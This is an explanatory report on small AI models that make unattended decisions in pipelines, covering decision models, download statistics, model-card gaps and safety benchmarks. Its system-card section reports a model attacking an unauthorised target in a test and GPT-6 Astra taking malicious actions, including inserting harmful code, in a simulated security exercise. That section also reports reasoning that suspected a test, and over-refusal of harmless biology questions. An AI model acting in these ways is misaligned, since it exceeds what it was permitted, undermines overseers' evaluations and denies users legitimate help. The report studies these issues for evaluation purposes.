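# Safety testing of small models that run unattended in high-volume pipelines

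## Small models and the decisions they make in automated pipelines

Small AI models are inexpensive models that software uses to sort, score, block and route text and images. One checks whether a photograph is fit to publish, another picks the team to handle a complaint, and another scores a card payment for signs of fraud. "Small" has no agreed cutoff, but it usually means up to roughly ten billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or, where a vendor does not publish the size, the cheapest model that vendor sells. Frontier models, at the other end of the range, are the most capable general models of their time. Companies mostly sell them as chat assistants or as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

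A small model of this sort usually runs as one step in a pipeline, a chain of software steps in which each step's output is the next step's input. It often runs unattended, meaning that most of its outputs take effect without a person looking at them. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, is often not the developer that made it.

Cost explains much of this. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one) for its frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, and $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the same family. A service that processes a million 500-token messages a day would pay $5,000 a day for input with Astra and $50 with Luna. Human readers cost more than either, because checking a million messages at ten seconds each takes about 350 people a full working day.

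### From an input to an action

The encoder classifier is the oldest of the designs now in common use. It takes a text or an image and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. A neural network called an encoder turns the input into a few hundred numbers that summarise it, and a final layer turns those into one raw number per label. A formula called softmax then converts the raw numbers into scores that add up to 1. Each label's score is e raised to its raw number, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the labels. With only two labels, if a photograph gets a raw 3 for "explicit" and a raw 1 for "normal", the score for "explicit" is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Where labels can overlap, as when a comment is both an insult and a threat, developers score each label separately.

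The rest of the pipeline is ordinary code. A deployer might set it to block any photograph that scores above 0.9, hold those between 0.6 and 0.9 for a moderator, and publish the others. The photograph in the example would go to a moderator.

A small generative model produces a label less directly. It is the same sort of model that runs a chatbot, only smaller, and the developer prompts it with something like "Reply with one word: billing, engineering or support". The model writes text, and software called a parser has to find the label in it. The reply may be "billing", but it may also be "This looks like a billing issue", a refusal, or a department that does not exist. A crude parser that searches for the word "billing" will send "This is not a billing question" to the billing team. Many vendors let developers force the reply into a fixed format, which prevents most malformed answers, but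 the developer still has to decide whether the pipeline should try again, use a default or stop when one gets through. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the post with which the start-up TypeSafe AI launched an alternative, criticizes chat-style models partly because their text has to be parsed and validated.

A decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The developer declares the possible answers in advance. TypeSafe calls this a "System One model". The programmer Willison (2026) preferred "decision model" in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, and Microsoft now uses that name too.

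Decision models take three types of question, and one support ticket can illustrate all three. Microsoft (2026), announcing the second version of its decision model, gives the example of a customer who writes "I was charged twice for my subscription." According to a Korean developer forum's summary, PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), Microsoft's documentation shows how to ask three things about one ticket in a single request: whether the customer has written before, which team should take the ticket, and how severe it is. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

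For a yes/no question, such as whether the customer has written before, the developer supplies a statement and the model returns an estimated probability that it is true, such as 0.12. TypeSafe calls this type "Noul", short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for a single coin toss. OpenAI calls it a "predicate".

Deciding which team should handle a ticket is a choice question. If the options are billing, technical support and account management, the model might give them probabilities of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02, and the pipeline then sends the ticket to billing.

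Rating severity requires a score question, which places the ticket on a scale of ordered levels, such as 0 (trivial) to 3 (urgent). Microsoft's model multiplies each level by its probability and adds the results. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5. A ticket with even odds of being trivial or urgent would also score 1.5. The model also returns the probability of each level, but a pipeline that keeps only the score can't distinguish the two tickets. Microsoft's documentation advises developers to use scores for ranking and cutoffs rather than as absolute grades.

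Almeida writes that Jev, TypeSafe's first decision model, cannot hallucinate. This is true only in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return an answer the developer did not declare. It can still choose the wrong answer and send a ticket to the wrong queue, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. These models also give no reasons for the probabilities they return. In *Release*, a note on a plugin he had made, Willison (2026) gave OpenAI's version a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals. It returned a probability of 0.0, which was correct, but had it been wrong there would have been no explanation to inspect. Willison regards this as a step back towards black-box machine learning, since a chat model will at least offer a justification, if not always a reliable one. Deployers have to test whether the probabilities themselves are trustworthy.

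### The spread of decision models since September 2026

TypeSafe released Jev on 14 September 2026. Willison found that within a week developers had begun to rebuild it on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of these projects, Kev, came in three sizes, all small. OpenAI announced its Decisions API (an interface through which one program calls another) at its developer conference at the end of September, and Microsoft followed on 9 October.

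| Decision model | Available from (2026) | Built on | Price per million input tokens | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe) | 14 September, early access | TypeSafe's own design | $0.042 | 70 to 500 milliseconds |
| Kev (open weights) | by 21 September | Qwen 3.5, at 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters | none; the user runs it | depends on the hardware |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 9 October | Qwen3.5-9B | $0.042 | about 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol |
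| Decisions API (OpenAI) | 22 October, after a public beta | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | about 150 milliseconds |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | 18 November | Gemma 4 26B | $0.042 | more than twice as fast as Decision-1 |

The prices cover input only, because none of these vendors charges for output. The response times come from the vendors and are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's figure of 150 milliseconds comes from its conference, according to the Chinese technology news item *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (杨, 2026). One customer, the customer-service company Sierra, gave a more practical figure for the finished product of under 280 milliseconds for 95% of calls, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

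For most buyers, the gain over a small generative model is more in speed than in price. OpenAI charges the same ten cents for input whether Luna writes text or returns probabilities, so the saving on a one-word label is small. According to the same news report, the payments company Ramp found the Decisions API four times faster than Luna and 30% cheaper. Speed matters because delays add up when one step waits for another. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, repeats Microsoft's calculation that an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 successive decisions adds two seconds to the job.

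Claims about quality are harder to settle. On 36 benchmarks chosen by Microsoft, with 147,137 questions in total, Decision-1 had the highest average accuracy at 83.5%, only 1.2 points ahead of Jev at 82.3%. Choosing the benchmarks gives a vendor an advantage. On JevBench, an independent leaderboard, Decision-1 ranked seventh of 14 comparable commercial models the day after its launch, behind both Jev and OpenAI's product, PyTorchKR reported.

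Open-weight versions also multiplied. Liquid AI released one with three billion parameters, and H2O.ai released one with four billion. By mid-October, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held 129 open decision-model projects, 84 of them based on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 董's article *微软新模型底座是阿里Qwen，超六成决策模型都基于Qwen开发* on a Chinese financial news site. Many of these projects therefore build on the same model family and may share its weaknesses.

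Deployers can also swap the small model behind millions of decisions by changing a few settings. Microsoft copied the format of Jev's requests so closely that a developer can switch a pipeline between the two by changing the address, the login details and the model's name. However, PyTorchKR warns that Microsoft's documentation does not mention the separate confidence figure that Jev returns.

Decision models do not have to be small. Microsoft built Decision-1.1, which does the same job as smaller decision models, on a model with 26 billion parameters. That is well above the usual cutoff for a small model, but Microsoft did not change the price.

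### What download counts show about scale

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of AI models, and its download counts are the closest public measure of how much people use small ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on all 1.86 million models on the site. The most downloaded was Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, an image classifier that detects sexual content. The paper suggests that people use it for moderation and compliance. About a third of the models had no model card, the page where developers are supposed to document a model.

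Small models also dominate among those that generate text. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those under ten billion parameters accounted for roughly 75% of downloads. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. These figures exclude classifiers because Lambert and Brand left out models that do not generate text, but they note that small specialised models such as classifiers can dominate download numbers.

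Downloads, however, are a poor measure of use and can overstate or understate it. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. Software teams use automated systems to rebuild and test a program after every change, and each run may download the model again. Bots also add to the count. Lambert and Brand note that these automated downloads particularly inflate the counts of small models, since developers may use one small model in tests to represent every model with the same architecture.

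*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face as of 30 September 2025. GPT-2, a 137-million-parameter model from 2019, was first with 11.6 million downloads, and Meta's OPT-125m, which is smaller still, was second with 8.1 million. Only 218 users had liked OPT-125m, while Llama-3.1-8B had 4,689 likes despite having fewer downloads. Few people would choose GPT-2 or OPT-125m for a new product in 2025, so test systems are the likelier source of the traffic.

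The opposite error, undercounting, may be larger. A company that copies the explicit-image classifier to its own servers and runs ten million photographs a day through it adds one download to the count. Cloud services keep their own copies of popular models, so Hugging Face may not count their customers' use. Jev, the Decisions API and both Microsoft models are not counted at all, because their makers do not offer the weights for download.

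Lambert and Brand defend using download counts by saying that their other usage data point the same way. That is a reasonable defence for their purpose, which is to compare developers and countries. The counts are good evidence that people download small models most, but they give no indication of how many posts, payments or job applications those models sort in a day.

### What the decisions are about

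Content moderation is the most familiar use. A platform can have a model choose among a few set responses to each post, such as allowing it, limiting its reach or passing it to a human reviewer. Banks and shops also use models to score payments for fraud, and employers use them to screen job applications.

The file-storage company Box uses the Decisions API to classify business documents and send them to the right next step, with low-confidence cases going to reviewers. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, Box reported that the API chose routes about five times faster with the same accuracy. The test covered 30 certificates of insurance, too few to show how often the model makes mistakes. Microsoft's Xbox researchers ran more than 10,000 player comments through Decision-1, according to 董.

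A newer use of small models is to check the work of other AI systems. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, scores the risk of an AI agent's commands before the agent executes them. Microsoft's documentation suggests asking a model whether an agent's next action would touch live data, or whether a document contains a prompt injection, meaning text placed in an input so that a model treats it as an instruction.

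Moderation, fraud flags and applicant screening affect people directly. A wrong answer takes down someone's post, freezes a payment or ends an application, and the person may never learn that a model was involved. Document routing and command checks usually affect people indirectly, as when an insurance claim sits in the wrong queue or a service goes down after a bad command, although one approved command can do a lot of damage. Willison worries most about applicant screening. He hopes nobody will rank applicants with Jev, because a bare number can hide all sorts of bias.

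### The terms for errors

A few terms recur in tests of such models, and a filter for explicit photographs can illustrate them. The threshold is the score above which the pipeline acts, in this case by blocking the photograph. A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags, such as a family picture from the beach. A false negative is a harmful item that it passes. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

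The base rate is the share of all inputs that belong to a given class. If 5 in every 1,000 photographs are explicit, the base rate is 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that were correctly flagged. If a filter flags 200 photographs and 150 of them are explicit, its precision is 75%.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it assigns an 80% probability are right.

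Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and 99.5% would be an excellent result. Microsoft reports an average of 78.8% for Decision-1.1 across 102 benchmarks, though many everyday sorting jobs are easier than benchmark questions. At a million decisions a day, 99.5% accuracy leaves 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 errors a day. The percentage doesn't show what kind of errors they are. If 0.5% of photographs are explicit, a filter that passes every photograph is also 99.5% accurate, and its 5,000 errors are all the explicit photographs it received that day.

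## What small models are tested for before release, compared with frontier models

A deployer's first evidence about how a model fails is whatever its developer has published, commonly a model card or a system card. Model cards, a format Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly cover intended use, performance and limitations. Developers of frontier models publish system cards at release, which are much longer and describe how the developer tested the model and what safeguards surround it.

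### The most and least expensive models in one family

OpenAI's GPT-6 family allows a fairly clean comparison because the company tested its most expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, and its cheapest, GPT-6 Luna, within weeks of each other. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and on 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on Luna and GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost alternative to Astra.

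Astra and Luna faced the same set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help that a model has learned to refuse. Other AI models generated the prompts in five categories of biological, violent and cyber harm, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of them, depending on the category, and Luna between 73.0% and 89.3%. The gap was widest in the category "Bio: severe", where 1.8% of the attacks worked on Astra and 27.0% on Luna. Luna still did far better than OpenAI's previous frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on which about 90% of the same attacks worked, but this comparison overstates Luna's advantage because the attackers had instructions to break earlier GPT models.

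OpenAI also tested Astra and Luna for resistance to prompt injection and for alignment, which here means staying within what the user has authorised and reporting honestly on the work. In one alignment test, the model had to solve a very hard hacking exercise, and the testers planted an easier target that it had no permission to attack. Neither Astra nor Luna tried to attack the planted target, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the previous version, tried to in 19.7% of runs.

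Up to this point the cheap model got much the same treatment as the expensive one. The table shows where they part.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna, September appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of jailbreaks | 91.5% to 98.3% refused | 73.0% to 89.3% refused |
| Prompt injection | OpenAI's automated attacks, plus 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan | OpenAI's automated attacks |
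| Obeying restrictions, honesty with users | yes | yes |
| Replay of past coding tasks to look for misconduct | 54,218 tasks | none reported |
| Ability to disguise its written reasoning | yes | left out |
| Biology tests for the highest risk level | yes | not required |
| Outside evaluation of alignment | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | none reported |

OpenAI gives a reason for only some of these gaps. It skipped the highest-level biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test one level down, which is a sensible way to save effort. It said that leaving Luna out of the reasoning tests was "in line with previous system cards", but did not explain why.

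The lack of outside evaluation matters most because a developer's own tests can miss misconduct, as happened with Astra. OpenAI's planted-target test had found no misconduct by Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran a related test, a simulated security exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes trying to insert harmful code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

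Outside tests also have weaknesses. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the exercise was a simulation, so nobody knows how often it would do the same on a real network. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and found low rates of misbehaviour. It warned that these rates were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra's reasoning so often mentioned being under test. Even so, the outside evaluators found a failure that the developer's most similar test had missed. Luna has the same clean result on the planted-target test but no outside result to compare it with.

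### What Luna's documents offer a deployer

A more basic problem for a deployer who wants Luna to sort messages is that the September appendix describes Luna as an assistant. The appendix has no section on calibration or on whether error rates differ between groups of people. Its jailbreak figures count refusals to give harmful help in writing, but the Decisions API doesn't produce text.

OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna was too quick to refuse on 4.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 1.1% for its predecessor. If the same tendency affects the probabilities that Luna returns, a content filter built on Luna would flag too many harmless posts about medicine or laboratory work. This is a guess, but a deployer could check it in an afternoon with a few hundred such posts.

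The appendix also came out about a week before the Decisions API, so it could hardly have covered the API. OpenAI has since published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026), which again has chapters on jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, hallucinations and alignment, and adds a benchmark on mental health. OpenAI's index of such documents, *Deployment safety*, lists a further addendum on Luna dated 29 October, but has no separate entry for the Decisions API.

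The API's general release fell between those two updates, so a deployer needs to find out which version of Luna the API uses and which card describes it. The release announcement, OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), has a section on building and evaluating a first decision, which suggests OpenAI expects developers to do some of the testing themselves.

OpenAI sometimes documents a classifier separately. For example, the same index lists a model card for one that detects images of child sexual abuse.

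Outsiders have also reviewed the documentation for Luna's line of models. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, from an Irish research group, scores the public summary of training data that OpenAI issued for the previous version. It gives the document itself about 87 out of 100 for transparency and 66 for usefulness. A good score is welcome, but a model with a perfect data summary could still misroute half the complaints it handles.

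### Cards for open models

Small open models usually come with far less documentation than frontier models. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, but their count doesn't show what the other models' cards contain.

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, examined the model cards of 500 sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive, negative or neutral and which companies use on reviews and customer messages. These were the most downloaded of the 1,207 such models they found on Hugging Face in August 2024. Four people checked every card against the 39 items in Hugging Face's own template, such as training data, test results and intended use. They marked each item as fully, partly or not provided, and the majority decided the final mark.

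Of the model cards, 96% gave no information on bias, risks and limitations, and more than half lacked key details of the training process. Only about 15% of the models had disclosed their training data.

The 100 most downloaded models in the study accounted for over 99.99% of all downloads, so hardly anyone used the other 400. The widely used models may have had better cards, but most of those cards still did not cover bias. If 96% of the 500 cards did not mention bias, only about 20 did. Even if all 20 belonged to the top 100, about 80 of the most used sentiment models would still have had cards with nothing on the subject.

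Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance. This need not be dishonest, since developers usually test on data from the same source as their training data, and scores tend to drop on data from other sources. Either way, the reported scores are likely to overstate how well a model will perform for a deployer, whose data always come from another source.

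Can a deployer rely on popularity instead, on the theory that thousands of users would have noticed a bad model? The same study tested this. The researchers ran the models on tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences about finance, after dividing the test items into easy, ambiguous and hard ones. They measured performance by F1, a single figure that combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds:

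F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then compared each model's rank by F1 with its rank by downloads, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.27 on easy tweets, 0.26 on easy reviews, and 0.09 on hard tweets, the last too low to distinguish from chance. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two rankings have in common, which here is at most about 7%.

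After the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on each dataset, the link weakened or reversed. For easy and ambiguous tweets and reviews, it was between −0.09 and −0.15, so the more popular models did slightly worse. For hard ones, it was slightly positive, at 0.15 and 0.21.

A model called german-sentiment-bert ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by performance on easy tweets, which Kadasi and colleagues attribute to "popularity bias". But the tweets were in English and the model, as its name indicates, is for German, so its users may have had excellent reasons to download it. The weak correlation between downloads and performance therefore reflects both popular models that are mediocre and good models applied to the wrong task. Both are concerns for deployers, and the study doesn't separate them.

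*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones consistently had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. When popularity was measured by downloads, a statistical model using 31 such features ranked a random popular model above a random unpopular one about 86% of the time. Wu and colleagues also cite a study by Jones and colleagues that graded cards from 0 to 5 and found higher grades among the 1,000 most downloaded models than among the 1,000 least downloaded.

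A model card can be long without reporting any safety tests. None of the 31 features records a test for bias, calibration or robustness. They include the number of words, tables, images and licences, and the closest to testing is a yes or no for whether the developer filled in the performance results field.

The study is also weakest on the smallest models. To remove empty entries, Wu and colleagues dropped everything under 300 mebibytes, about half of the models then remaining. At the usual four bytes per parameter, a single copy of any model with fewer than about 79 million parameters is under that limit, and many text classifiers are that small.

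### Whether small models need less testing

Frontier developers test for many capabilities that most small models don't have. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November for the next version of Astra and Sol, has separate chapters on biological weapons, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. A classifier with 100 million parameters doesn't need to be tested for whether it could help build a pathogen. Laws that base duties on the amount of computing used in training follow similar reasoning. Requiring a government institute to examine every small model would arguably also be unfair, because a student who uploads a sentiment classifier can't commission such an examination. The rule would mostly lead to fewer open models.

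This argument holds for classifiers, but not for every cheap model. OpenAI treats Luna as having "High" capability, its second most serious level, in both biology and cybersecurity. Luna exceeded the company's threshold on two of the four biology tests for that level. On one of them, which covers troubleshooting experiments with viruses, it scored 49.1% against a threshold of 31%. Luna is well behind Astra at hacking. On a test of writing working attacks for recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time and Luna never did. Price is therefore a poor guide to capability, and a deployer who wants to skip the dangerous-capability tests needs some evidence that the model is weak.

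Supporters of lighter testing can also point out that a decision model can't write a phishing email or talk someone into self-harm. This removes whole categories of risk that take up many pages of a system card, but it doesn't limit what the rest of the pipeline does with the model's answer, such as a risk score for an AI agent's command.

More often, each mistake does little harm but there are many of them. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless posts, and each author needs ten minutes to appeal. At a million harmless posts a day, the filter would wrongly block 1,000 posts, and their authors would spend about 167 hours appealing. No single error would appear in a list of AI incidents. This volume is also easy to reach. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* reported that OpenAI has doubled the number of questions one request can carry to 400, so a million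 decisions now fit into 2,500 requests.

The risk depends on how many companies use the same model, as well as on the volume within each company. Suppose ten employers use screening software that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. If the ten systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten run the same model with the same question and threshold, and the applicant sends each the same documents, the chance is 5%. Real cases fall somewhere between, since employers word their questions differently and want different things. But none of the ten would find the problem in its own tests, because each would measure a 5% error rate in either case.

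The best argument for lighter testing by developers is that deployers can test the model better. They have the real inputs and know how much harm a mistake would do them. Running the tests also costs little. At Luna's price, 10,000 test messages of 500 tokens each cost 50 cents. Most of the expense is in labeling the messages with the right answers. A person who takes ten seconds per message needs about 28 hours to label all 10,000, which is still a small expense for a company that intends to automate the job for years.

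Deployers may not run even an easy test, and there seem to be no figures on how many test at all. Box's trial on 30 insurance certificates was a test of sorts, and Box at least published the number. Most of the sentiment models' cards have no paragraph on limitations, although the developers know their models best and could write one with almost no effort.

It also makes little sense for every deployer to repeat some tests. If 1,000 companies use one model, each can label its own messages, but 1,000 separate studies of whether the model treats dialects of English differently would mostly measure the same thing. The developer can run that study once and publish the results. Most deployers also wouldn't think of every way to attack the model, while a developer sees attacks across all its customers.

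Lighter testing is therefore reasonable for dangerous capabilities, provided someone has shown that the model lacks them. It is much harder to defend for ordinary errors, because how much testing those need depends on how many decisions a model makes, what happens after each one and how many deployers share it, none of which has much to do with parameter count. A frontier system card would not supply the missing rates of ordinary errors either. OpenAI built many of Astra's tests from difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so a company that paid a hundred times more for Astra would still have to measure how often the model misroutes complaints.

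### A checklist for reading a model card

1. Match the version. Check that the card describes the exact model in the pipeline, including any update or compressed copy. Luna's documents changed twice in October 2026 alone.
2. Compare the intended use with the planned one: the language, the type of input, the length of the texts and the meaning of each label. If the card gives no intended use, treat the planned one as untested.
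3. Find out where the test data came from. Scores on data from the same source as the training data are likely to be too high for anyone else.
4. Look for false positives and false negatives separately, with the threshold that produced them.
5. Look for error rates by group, such as by dialect, sex or age, and for the number of examples in each group.
6. If the pipeline uses the model's probabilities, look for a test of calibration.
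7. For robustness, note what the attackers could do. In Gray Swan's tests the estimated rate of successful attacks on Astra was 8.5% when the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, and a figure for a single attempt would have been lower.
8. Check who ran the tests. For outside evaluators, note how long they had, which version they saw and what reservations they expressed.
9. List the tests that the developer left out and the reason for each. "The model scored below one we had already tested" is a reason that a reader can check.
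10. Put everything that is missing on the list of tests to run before launch. With most open classifiers, that list will start with bias and limitations.

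## Why safety benchmarks made for chat models mislead on small ones

A deployer who has to fill the gaps in a model card will first look for a ready-made test. The best-known safety tests are benchmarks for chat models, which send the model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. These benchmarks also run on small models without raising an error, but the scores can mean very little.

### How a judge-scored benchmark works

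*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines five benchmarks into one suite and tests 24 prominent language models on it. In most of the benchmarks, the model under test replies in free text to a prompt, such as a request for help with a scam, and a second language model, the judge, scores the reply.

Safety benchmarks often score replies on a three-step scale. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark of 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, gives 0 to a reply with detailed help for the risky activity, even if it includes a warning. A refusal gets 1, whatever its wording. A reply that is ambiguous, or that neither engages with the request nor refuses it, gets 0.5. The HELM software can then average the scores, which counts each reply scored 0.5 as half a refusal.

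The middle score hardly matters for the best frontier models. GPT-5 averaged 0.98 on HarmBench, one of the suite's sets of harmful requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Each ambiguous reply loses half a point, so at most 4% of GPT-5's replies could have been ambiguous. An average of 0.5 is much harder to interpret, because the model may have refused half the requests and obeyed the rest, or it may never have given a recognisable answer.

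### The Kansas study

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, University of Kansas, 2026) reports 741,312 evaluations of 26 open models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five suites. GPT-4o judged the replies on three of the suites, and SALAD-Bench has its own judge. The fifth suite, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias and needs no judge.

| Suite | Prompts per model | Ambiguous replies, average | Lowest and highest model |
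|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (AIR-Bench 2024) | 5,694 | 35% | 7% and 81% |
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | 29% | 11% and 54% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 55% | 10% and 92% |
| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | 6% (16 models) | – |
| BBQ | 1,000 | does not apply | – |

Shaik and colleagues write that ambiguous judgments dominate, but the averages of their per-model results support this only for HarmBench. The SALAD-Bench figure is also the least reliable of the four. The benchmark's judge returns a probability that a reply is unsafe, and the researchers split those probabilities into three bands with a statistical method that looks for natural breaks. This method produces a middle band whether or not the replies in it have anything in common.

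The rate of ambiguous scores varies more between models than between suites. Eight models got an ambiguous score on more than half of AirBench, and six of those were GPT-2 and OPT models from 2019 and 2022, trained only to continue text. Qwen 2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B, which were also trained to follow instructions, got ambiguous scores on 7%. A deployer using a recent model of that kind will therefore see fewer ambiguous scores on AirBench, though Llama 3.2-3B's rate on HarmBench was still 18%. The study includes no models above four billion parameters.

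To find out what predicts an ambiguous score, the researchers measured six properties of each prompt and six of each reply. Ambiguity was more common when replies were long, dense with content words and improbable as English, and less common when they were coherent and stayed close to the prompt's subject. Statistical models trained on such measurements distinguished ambiguous replies from the others with a balanced accuracy of 77% on AirBench and 79% on HarmBench, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on six language models left out of the training data. Parameter count was only weakly correlated with ambiguity (−0.27, which could be chance), while instruction tuning had the strongest correlation, at −0.49.

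A second judge is of limited help. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model than any under test, also scored the replies of 16 models. On HarmBench it gave the same score as GPT-4o 75% of the time, and most of the disagreements involved an ambiguous score of 0.5. Of the 3,533 replies that GPT-4o scored as ambiguous, Llama scored 14% as harmful, 12% as safe and the rest as ambiguous too, so counting them all as harmful or all as safe isn't justified. The judges agreed more often on Simple Safety Tests, at 81%. But one scored 0 and the other 1 on 11% of replies there, compared with 4% on HarmBench, so a low share of ambiguous scores doesn't guarantee that the other scores are right.

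### How two models swap places

An invented example shows how much depends on the middle score, the one given to ambiguous responses. Two models each receive 100 harmful requests. Model A refuses 5, complies with 10 and responds ambiguously to the other 85. Model B refuses 40, complies with 50 and responds ambiguously to 10.

| Treatment of ambiguous replies | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
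| Count as 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.450 | A |
| Leave out | 5/15 = 0.333 | 40/90 = 0.444 | B |
| Count as harmful | 0.05 | 0.40 | B |
| Count as safe | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |

On the usual scale A is slightly safer, and once the 0.5 scores are dropped B is clearly ahead. No reply has changed.

Two of the Kansas models have nearly the same average score on AirBench, although their replies differ widely. OPT-125M refused 8% of requests, complied with 11% and gave ambiguous replies to 81%, for an average of 0.49. Qwen 2.5-3B refused 44%, complied with 47% and gave ambiguous replies to 8%, for an average of 0.48. These averages fit a scale on which a refusal scores 1, an ambiguous reply 0.5 and compliance 0. Without the ambiguous replies, OPT-125M's average falls to 0.42 and Qwen's stays at 0.48.

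Shaik and colleagues ranked the 16 models under six treatments, the four above plus scores of 0.25 and 0.75. On HarmBench, a model's best and worst ranks were 7.4 places apart on average with GPT-4o as judge, and 4.5 places apart with Llama. On Simple Safety Tests, where few replies are ambiguous, the ranks moved by about one place.

### Inability that looks like safety

A model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with gibberish gets 0.5 because it has not complied. But it has not refused either, and it would probably have answered a request for a cake recipe with the same gibberish. The score therefore doesn't distinguish refusal from inability.

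The four sizes of GPT-2 show the effect on AirBench. The smallest averaged 0.59, the next 0.54, and the two largest 0.46. Harmful replies rose with size, from 7% to 25%, presumably because the larger versions write more coherently. The judge also scored 24% of the smallest model's replies as refusals, although nobody had trained GPT-2 to refuse, so some of the 1s must be as accidental as the 0.5s.

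In chat models, by contrast, greater capability tends to be mistaken for safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of them and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) proposed a judge that measures both a model's willingness and its ability to help with a harmful request.

Some of the apparent safety of small models is inability, and the amount varies. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had an automated judge sort 200 harmless answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Genuine refusals made up 40.0% of these answers, and unusable answers or excuses about the language made up 51.5%. The second figure falls to 34.5% if vague answers, which might be deliberate, don't count as failures.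 Nobody checked the sorting by hand. In the larger models, at least 70% of such answers were refusals.

*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on US crime, found the opposite in Gemma-2B. The model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack method, and could write detailed instructions when an attack succeeded. Its low harmfulness scores were mostly due to real refusals. Testers can tell the two kinds of model apart only by counting refusals separately.

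Researchers sometimes count refusals with a list of phrases such as "I cannot" instead of a judge model, but such a list can miss many of them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, checked one list against human labels on 90 replies from models under two billion parameters, and it found a third of the refusals. It missed some because one family of models used a curly apostrophe that the list didn't contain. The researchers deliberately included cases like this in the sample, but even without them the list found only 60%. WildGuard, a judge model with seven billion parameters, found 95%, though about one in six of the replies it marked as refusals weren't refusals.

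A model that is too weak to give dangerous advice is safe in that narrow respect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon, while GPT-5 might. But a deployer who reads 0.59 as a sign of good training will expect the model to behave well in other ways too, and a model too weak to understand a harmful request may also fail to understand a customer's complaint.

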